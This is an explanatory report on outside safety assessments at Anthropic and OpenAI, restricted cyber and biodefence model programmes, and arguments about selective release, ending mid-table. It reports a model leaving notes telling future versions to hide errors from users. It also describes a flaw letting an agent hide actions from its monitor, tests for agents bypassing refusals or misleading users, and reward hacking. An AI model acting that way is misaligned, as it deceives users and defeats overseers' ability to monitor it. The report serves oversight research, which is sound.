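But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore know that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but not why. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgment more than it would like.

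Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that describing exactly what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, and METR worries about it too. But the argument is also convenient for Anthropic because the same details are commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction.

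### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, while California was suing the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" of its models in 80 incidents. ITPro reports that OpenAI described the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on independent assessments that it had signed with other AI developers. It chose Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which test models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

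| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Unclear | Staff approved by OpenAI | Interpretability researchers |
| Length | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
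| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, including versions from partway through training | Versions from partway through that run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Internals of models in training |
| Records | Relevant code, training data, rewards, reasoning and flagged behaviour | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected tests, past transcripts, hidden reasoning and safety documents | Unclear |
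| Contact with staff | Employees chosen by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names | Unclear | Selected researchers | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | Yes | No | No, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Yes |
| Redactions OpenAI may request | Confidential information, including evidence | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
| Promised reports | Two | Unclear | One | Findings as the work goes on |

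Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI had already found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes telling its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

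The new access lets Apollo check what OpenAI's training rewarded, which it couldn't do in its 2025 study of scheming. The claim about internal use will be harder to establish, because Apollo would have to show that something never happened, and it will see only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. At best, it can report that it found no attempt within those limits.

METR will study a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and the model may learn to get the reward in ways its developers did not intend. Within this run, METR can set its own priorities, search the transcripts and use experiments to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed in October, when it outlined a broad survey of misalignment. According to thezvi, METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents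 like the Hugging Face attack.

Transluce will check the tests themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tasks that measure, for example, whether an agent gets round an explicit refusal of permission, misleads users about obstacles, or obeys unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI says it needs to extend these to longer interactions and more realistic research work. It also compared test results with real use, and found that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite if models behaved well only under observation. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. An outside team could help a good deal by finding out how far such results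 depend on OpenAI's choice of tests.

Goodfire's role is closest to a contractor's, since OpenAI pays it and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire therefore shouldn't be counted as an independent check on OpenAI, but its work is no less useful for safety. It may even produce repairs sooner than the others, because its findings go straight to the people training the models.

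OpenAI's control over evidence is likely to affect what the public learns from the other assessors much more than its payments do. METR accepts free access to models but no compensation for any of its risk assessments. Apollo is paid but has agreed to publish its conclusions whatever they are.

### Who decides what the public learns

Transluce published its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under those terms, Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Non-public information is a very broad category, since it includes almost everything an embedded assessor sees. Anthropic's agreement with its embedded METR team limits redactions to a short list of subjects.

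Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that one of OpenAI's tests catches deception in a released model but misses it in a newer internal one, it could publish only the first, reassuring result. Transluce may say publicly that a restriction affected its conclusions, so readers could learn that something was left out, but not that it was unfavorable.

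This restriction protects OpenAI's plans for future products, but it also applies to the models the public knows least about, which may be more capable than anything on sale. METR's study of Anthropic relied on unreleased models to show how much faster progress had become, so leaving them out can change a study's conclusion.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a team had ignored a warning from the monitoring system, for instance, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the warning. A rule like this is sensible because an employee can misremember or know only part of a story. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report by declining to confirm it, at least when there is no written evidence.

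Both organisations can report some of the cases in which OpenAI withholds information or access. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI also agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report which additional access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and what difference this made. Readers will therefore be able to tell whether an assessor found nothing or was refused access.

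Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety at the company, and can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. Infobae reports that the committee can see full reports and speak with the evaluators. This is a useful protection against managers who might prefer to bury a finding, but it works only if the committee acts on what it reads. The public won't have the unredacted reports to judge whether it does.

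### How far this falls short of an employee's access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments were very narrow in scope and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

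Von Arx argued that conversations with employees show assessors their blind spots. Assessors can only ask for a particular record if they know it exists, and the person who knows may not be on OpenAI's list. Slack could help in the same way, though what people write there isn't always good evidence. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates very little weight.

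thezvi raises a different objection, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The METR, Apollo and Transluce projects could show that a model or a test is unsafe, but not that the company ignored its rules when it decided to use one. Transluce and OpenAI hope to do some of this later. They intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

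OpenAI replied that no standard yet exists for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use.

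Both sides can be right, because access can be deep on one question and absent on others. But OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Anthropic had given METR something close to that a month earlier, so the promise was not impractical. The November agreements are better seen as a start, and the follow-up with Transluce will be an early sign of whether OpenAI intends to go further.

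### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, after Altman's promise and before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the company had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

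OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but did not say publicly what else was involved.

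The researchers called this a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

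Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the information at issue, and the researchers can't easily rebut an accusation that nobody has spelled out. Either way, employees who see three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outside assessors may tell the next assessor as little as possible, even with permission to talk.

The three asked the Safety and Security Committee to make sure OpenAI kept working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and still intended to bring in evaluators. But after the November announcement, all three described the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He wrote that he had asked colleagues why, given Altman's promise, and that nobody had a good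 answer.

### What existing standards require

OpenAI is right that there is no accepted standard for embedded assessments in particular, but there are several for outside evaluations in general. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes. The code does not say what any of these would involve, so in January 2026 they proposed three access levels to match:

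| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Corresponding term in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative |

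OpenAI's agreements span more than one access level. Apollo, METR and Transluce will mainly send prompts to models and read records. Charnock and colleagues class prompting as black-box access even when the evaluator can see the model's chain of thought, which would put this work at AL1. But access to training data, rewards and internal test results goes far beyond the minimal information provided at AL1 and is closer to AL2 or AL3. Goodfire's analysis of model internals is nearer to white-box access.

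METR's project seems the best candidate for deeper access, because it concerns the largest run OpenAI has carried out. Access to activations or fine-tuning would help METR if the model recognises its tests. OpenAI has promised METR the access and resources agreed for the run, but that wording is too vague to tell whether it includes either.

The agreements do better on the time they give assessors. Transluce's six weeks come to about 28 working days, not counting Christmas and New Year's Day, and Apollo's four months come to more than 80. Both periods exceed the EU code's 20-day minimum and are long enough to design new tests.

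AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. One is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". How much access is sufficient depends on the question, so a company can meet the requirement by opening more of its systems or by agreeing to a narrower question. For example, Transluce may have enough access to judge a selection of OpenAI's tests but not to say whether OpenAI's models are safe. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions in its final report, which should at least make them easier to compare with those of later assessments.

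Charnock and colleagues' levels have a similar limitation for this purpose. They cover the model, information and time that evaluators get, but not whether evaluators can interview staff or publish their findings, which are the main points of dispute at OpenAI. METR's October proposals come closer to a standard for embedded work. They include private interviews with staff, timely publication, openness about any redactions or limits on access, and roughly the code and tools that an employee studying the same question would have.

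Some restrictions would be reasonable under any standard. Charnock and colleagues point to other industries, where auditors get temporary accounts, see only the information their role requires, and read documents in a supervised room. They also recommend a liaison to coordinate the work. A liaison can protect secrets and save the company's time without deciding which employees an assessor may question.

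### Safeguards so far

The November agreements don't appear to have produced any safeguards yet. Transluce starts in December, and Apollo did not say when its four months would begin. An earlier pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, before Altman made his promise, has led to repairs. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents inside the company. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. On site, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building.

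The assessors found several new vulnerabilities, CNA reports. One could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. They also identified a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. The first flaw is especially serious because a monitor can't detect actions that are hidden from it. If, hypothetically, a monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions it checks, but an agent hides half of its harmful actions, the monitor catches only 45% of the total. Sending more prompts to a model would probably not have revealed this flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

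OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but they had not verified this. Their findings describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so nobody outside the company knows how well the present version performs.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. Apollo and Transluce have better terms in this respect. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on another, broader assessment of the monitoring system, but they have not settled what it will cover. It would be a good opportunity to test the patches.

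## Restricted models for vetted defenders and scientists, 2026

The assessors inside OpenAI study the company's own models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also gave outsiders restricted models to use in protecting other things, such as web browsers, power grids and public health. The companies wanted these users to strengthen their defences before attackers had equally capable models.

### Project Glasswing

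On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns*, Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, and said the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Because the skill helps attackers as well as defenders, Anthropic withheld the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing.

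The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, bringing the total to about 50. They could scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

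In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations also had to meet its security requirements before getting the model.

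The first partners' agreements had confidentiality terms, which Anthropic said the partners had requested. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic loosened these terms in May so partners could tell other companies, governments and the press what they had found. Sharing these findings matters because many companies may use the same faulty software.

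In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers, all of which include a newer model, Mythos 5.1:

| Tier | Who can join | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks |
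| Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised test attacks |
| Specialized | A small group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight systems | The widest range of work, with the fewest restrictions |

Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, where Anthropic vets each member together with the US government.

### Many flaws, few known repairs

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that one partner, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Another partner, Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

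Anthropic later said that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and CNA reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. There seems to be no public count of how many the partners have fixed, so it's unclear how much safer their software has become.

More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. It reports flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and tracks the results on a public dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, recorded some of the first figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

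| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers therefore patched about 23 of these flaws a week, while Anthropic reported about 150. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic stopped sending new ones. This estimate is rough because some reports are duplicates or mistakes that need no patch, and Anthropic may not notice every repair.

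Checking and repairing flaws is now slower than finding them. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies can patch their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a less capable, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

In October, Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves. They don't have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but they have more work to do. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that of the 34 Stenberg had examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. The other nine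 still awaited a decision.

This may be consistent with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings that outside security firms checked were real. That figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without this check, so a maintainer can infer little from the figure about a typical report.

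The security company VulnCheck is more critical. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. It is unclear why this is lower than the dashboard's 629, though Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited just two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Most may have been of little use to attackers, or the fixes may have come in time.

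Outsiders can't inspect most of the evidence. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The ledger partly meets this objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code calculated from the finding's details. Nobody can practically work out the details from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't changed the finding since listing it, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

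### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI made its model available to many more defenders and varied how much it would help them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) describes three levels of access. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. A smaller group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with authorised test attacks.

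OpenAI illustrated the levels with a known flaw in software for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the public version refused, while the version for vetted defenders wrote one with instructions. Defenders can use such an exploit to check that a patch works. The vetted version refused to run it against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared that attack and tested it by taking over a practice server.

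OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The public could use GPT-5.5 itself, whereas it had no access to Mythos Preview when Glasswing launched. OpenAI's approach lets far more people use the model for ordinary work, but it relies on safeguards to block dangerous uses by people who haven't been vetted. UK AISI got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work.

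By late November, OpenAI had renamed the scheme Daybreak Trusted Access and changed the tiers:

| Tier | Who can get it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | Secure coding, code review and patching, with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, for work such as malware analysis and incident response |
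| Daybreak Red | Approved business and enterprise organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to special cyber models for advanced test attacks |

The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security for others, and says that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. Individuals must be at least 18 and protect their accounts with a physical security key, which makes an approved account harder for a criminal to take over.

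OpenAI learns more from these checks about who is using the model than about whose computers they are attacking. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, but an unauthorised attack can look much like an authorised one. OpenAI acknowledged in May that it needed more confidence about which systems people were targeting, and whether they had permission, before expanding access.

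### GPT-Rosalind and biodefence

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a restricted model for the life sciences. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports that the model reasons about molecules, proteins, genes and disease better than OpenAI's regular models. On 29 May OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for vetted developers to use the model to build defences against outbreaks and biological weapons. OpenAI also opened the model to selected US government bodies and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions.

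Academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams and small and medium-sized companies anywhere in the world can apply to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. Applicants describe on the form what they will build, how they will control access, and how they will make their results available to others. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their work. By contrast, GPT-2 partners needed OpenAI's approval before they could publish.

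The first participants had different plans:

| Participant | What it is | Use of GPT-Rosalind at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | US national laboratory | Examining whether AI can help scientists interpret data and choose promising medical countermeasures |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | University-affiliated research centre | Planned to add the model to a system that screens altered enzymes for treatments and studies of new threats |
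| CEPI | International coalition that funds vaccine development | Faster vaccine development, including for an Ebola outbreak |
| SecureDNA and Fourth Eon | Biosecurity organisations | DNA screening |

Most of these are aims. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says that Johns Hopkins "intends to integrate" the model, and Livermore's programme director said the work "may help" strengthen preparedness. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the Ebola strain in the current outbreak had no licensed vaccine. Giving CEPI a model might speed up the search for a vaccine, but OpenAI's announcement gives no measurement of the time saved.

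SecureDNA and Fourth Eon were already using the model, but there seem to be no public figures on how much it has improved their screening. By comparison, Microsoft's Paraphrase Project measured how many rewritten proteins the repaired screening programs caught. No participant in the OpenAI programme appears to have published a finished tool or a comparable result yet. That isn't surprising after six months, because medical research is slow, but the programme's value is still unproven.

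### How long the restrictions lasted

In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On one measure, OpenAI had already nearly caught up with GPT-5.5, which it released to the public in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. UK AISI then tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three of ten. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance.

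Anthropic released two more models of this class, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, about two months after Glasswing launched. It blocked Fable 5 from cybersecurity tasks. Within days, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took both offline. By October, vetted defenders could apply for Mythos 5.1 through all three tiers of the new scheme, and some could apply as individuals.

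OpenAI's next restricted release was much shorter, lasting 13 days. On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners at the government's request, and on 9 July it released the model to the public. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated the model between those dates and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

### What a head start is worth

A head start helps defenders only if they can find a flaw, confirm it, write a patch and get people to install it before attackers find the same flaw. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. Under its disclosure policy in May, it normally waited about another 45 days before publishing details so that users could update their software, which brings the total to about 59 days.

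A two-month head start is just long enough to patch a flaw if someone finds it in the first few days. With a 13-day head start, even a flaw found on the first day would typically be unpatched when the public got the model. Some defenders are faster, especially if they control both the code and the computers running it. A cloud company can repair its own servers in hours, but the maker of a home router may wait years for customers to install an update.

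Besides patching, defenders can use a short head start to add a firewall rule that blocks a likely attack, switch off a vulnerable feature, or set up monitoring to detect break-ins sooner. The partners who tested GPT-5.6 Sol could also tell OpenAI about weaknesses in its safeguards, which may have been more useful than any software repairs they could finish in 13 days.

In biology, a head start needs to be much longer. CEPI aims to develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, which would be exceptionally fast. A few weeks of early access isn't enough to develop a vaccine, but a screening company could use that time to improve its software. OpenAI can also keep GPT-Rosalind restricted after other models become public, though this will be less useful once other companies offer equally capable models without similar restrictions.

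Finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them also leaves a backlog of unrepaired flaws that someone else could discover. VulnCheck warned in June that attackers might exploit some of Anthropic's backlog before Anthropic had reported it. But the flaws existed before Anthropic found them, so the alternative was to leave them for attackers to find first. Anthropic can reduce the danger by reporting the most serious flaws first, which it says it tries to do.

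In November, Anthropic decided to cut the time it gives software makers before publishing serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting with flaws it reports from January 2027. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic argued that when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If so, a restricted model gives defenders less of an advantage than its release date suggests, because attackers with an older or rival model may find many of the same flaws.

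### Who gets chosen

Critics often object that these schemes favour large companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many recipients of its cyber models are universities or nonprofits. The 11 launch partners that MeriTalk names include one nonprofit, the Linux Foundation, and no universities. Anthropic says its June group included nonprofits but does not say how many. Most of the partners OpenAI named in May were technology companies, such as Cisco, Intel and Snyk.

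Starting with large companies makes sense because a repair to Apple's or Microsoft's software protects a huge number of people, and these companies have staff who can act on the findings. For open-source projects, OpenAI offers selected maintainers credits and conditional access to a tool that finds and repairs flaws, and Anthropic's Defense tier accepts maintainers and individual researchers.

But Anthropic's original budget was poorly matched to the problem it later identified. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Large companies already have engineers to fix bugs, whereas a volunteer may need paid help more than another list of bugs. Academics working alone also can't apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Red, so they need access through an approved organisation if they want OpenAI's newest models to refuse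 fewer of their requests.

Restrictions based on nationality are harder to defend. The June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, according to NDTV Profit, so it would have excluded many researchers at American universities. Anthropic believed the government issued the order after learning that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Governments have a legitimate interest in keeping powerful hacking tools from hostile states, but nationality is a crude test of whether a person is dangerous. It also excludes defenders whose work protects Americans, such as Stenberg, who is Swedish.

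Alex Stamos of Stanford University, formerly Facebook's head of security, saw no factual basis for the order. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that he reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon. He found that the model posed no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. Stamos works for an AI security company, but other security experts also criticised the government's action. The later tiers avoid this problem where they judge people by their role and record rather than their nationality.

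The GPT-5.6 Sol preview raised the related question of whether governments should approve a company's customers. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating, but The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI agreed to this as a short-term step, but wrote that government control of access should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to develop a "repeatable process" with the administration for future releases.

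OpenAI also has a commercial reason to object, since it earns more by selling a model to everyone. A government can contribute things a company lacks, such as intelligence about an applicant's links to a hostile state. That is a reasonable argument for involving the government in Anthropic's top tier, where members may test power grids and flight systems with very few restrictions.

The argument for restricting access is weaker when the public will get the model two weeks later. CAISI could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the government choosing OpenAI's customers. The voluntary framework that President Trump ordered on 2 June allows agencies to examine a model for up to 30 days before release, but Quartz reports that the customer list went beyond that framework. Such a list also lets officials reward or punish companies, which is a concern because the same administration had ordered agencies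 to stop using Anthropic's products after a political dispute. At the time of the preview, OpenAI had not named any of the approved customers, so outsiders couldn't check whether officials had chosen them for their ability to do defensive work.

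## Whether selective sharing can replace public release

OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with four partners in 2019, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations in 2026. In both cases the company chose who got the model, whereas with a public release anyone can get the model without asking the company. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* sorts release arrangements into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. As a system becomes more open, outsiders can study it more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over misuse.

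| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few outputs the developer picked | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Smaller versions first | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or chat program | Midjourney |
| API | Automated queries, and sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, including the training data | BLOOM |

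A developer can open a model to everyone or share it selectively, known as "gating" access, at the hosted, API and downloadable levels. Meta gated a download when it sent LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and Anthropic gated a hosted model when it opened Mythos Preview to its partners. Anthropic could later withdraw access, but Meta couldn't recall the weights once researchers had them.

### The argument for substitution

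Shevlane's case for structured access starts from the fact that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. If the developer hosts the model, people can use it without getting a copy. Publishing only part of the file doesn't work as well, because people who know enough to use a model for good can usually also use it for harm. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't generate replies with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete system.

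Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* adds that being able to withdraw access helps with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects, they can no longer reverse them. While the model stays private, outside researchers could send the company their analysis code, and the company could run it on the model and return the results. The company could also give them special logins, or versions of the model from earlier in its training.

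Shevlane claimed only that such access could recover some of the advantages of open source. To conclude that selective sharing can replace public release, one has to accept three stronger premises:

1. Safety researchers can do their work with limited access.
2. A chosen group of researchers can find enough of what matters.
3. Withholding the model from everyone else prevents real harm.

Two papers set out much of the debate. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that some models will be too risky to open, at least at first, and that developers can get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on those benefits and finds that research has not established how much danger open models add.

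### Is limited access enough?

How much access researchers need depends on their field, as Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy shows, and interpretability research needs some of the deepest. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought interpretability methods were too immature to run on the largest models, so opening those models would help little. OpenAI has since agreed to let Goodfire analyse its models' internals during training, which suggests that the methods have improved and that interpretability researchers don't always need public weights.

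A more serious difficulty is that the company controls the conditions of the experiment. Kapoor and colleagues describe researchers who needed a language model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech. Most closed models would have suppressed the abuse and spoiled the simulation. Companies also regularly retire old models, after which nobody outside can repeat a study that used them. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the same experiment years later.

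Companies could solve both problems without publishing anything. They could switch off the filters for approved researchers and keep a model version available after newer ones replace it, which Charnock and colleagues call stable access. Independent teams could then repeat an evaluation and see whether the company had reported only its best runs. But the company would have to keep paying to run an obsolete model, partly so that outside researchers could challenge its results.

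In some ways, selected researchers can see more than the public does after a full release of the weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that weights alone don't show where a model's biases came from or whether it was trained on the test questions. Researchers need the training data for that, which developers of open-weight models often withhold. Apollo is due to see training data at OpenAI. The first premise is therefore mostly right about how deeply outsiders can study a model, but they can't count on keeping that access.

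### Can a chosen few find enough?

Suppose that a model has a hidden flaw and that each team studying it has a probability *p* of finding the flaw. If *n* teams work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With invented but plausible numbers, this gives:

| Who studies the model | Chance for each team | Chance that someone finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
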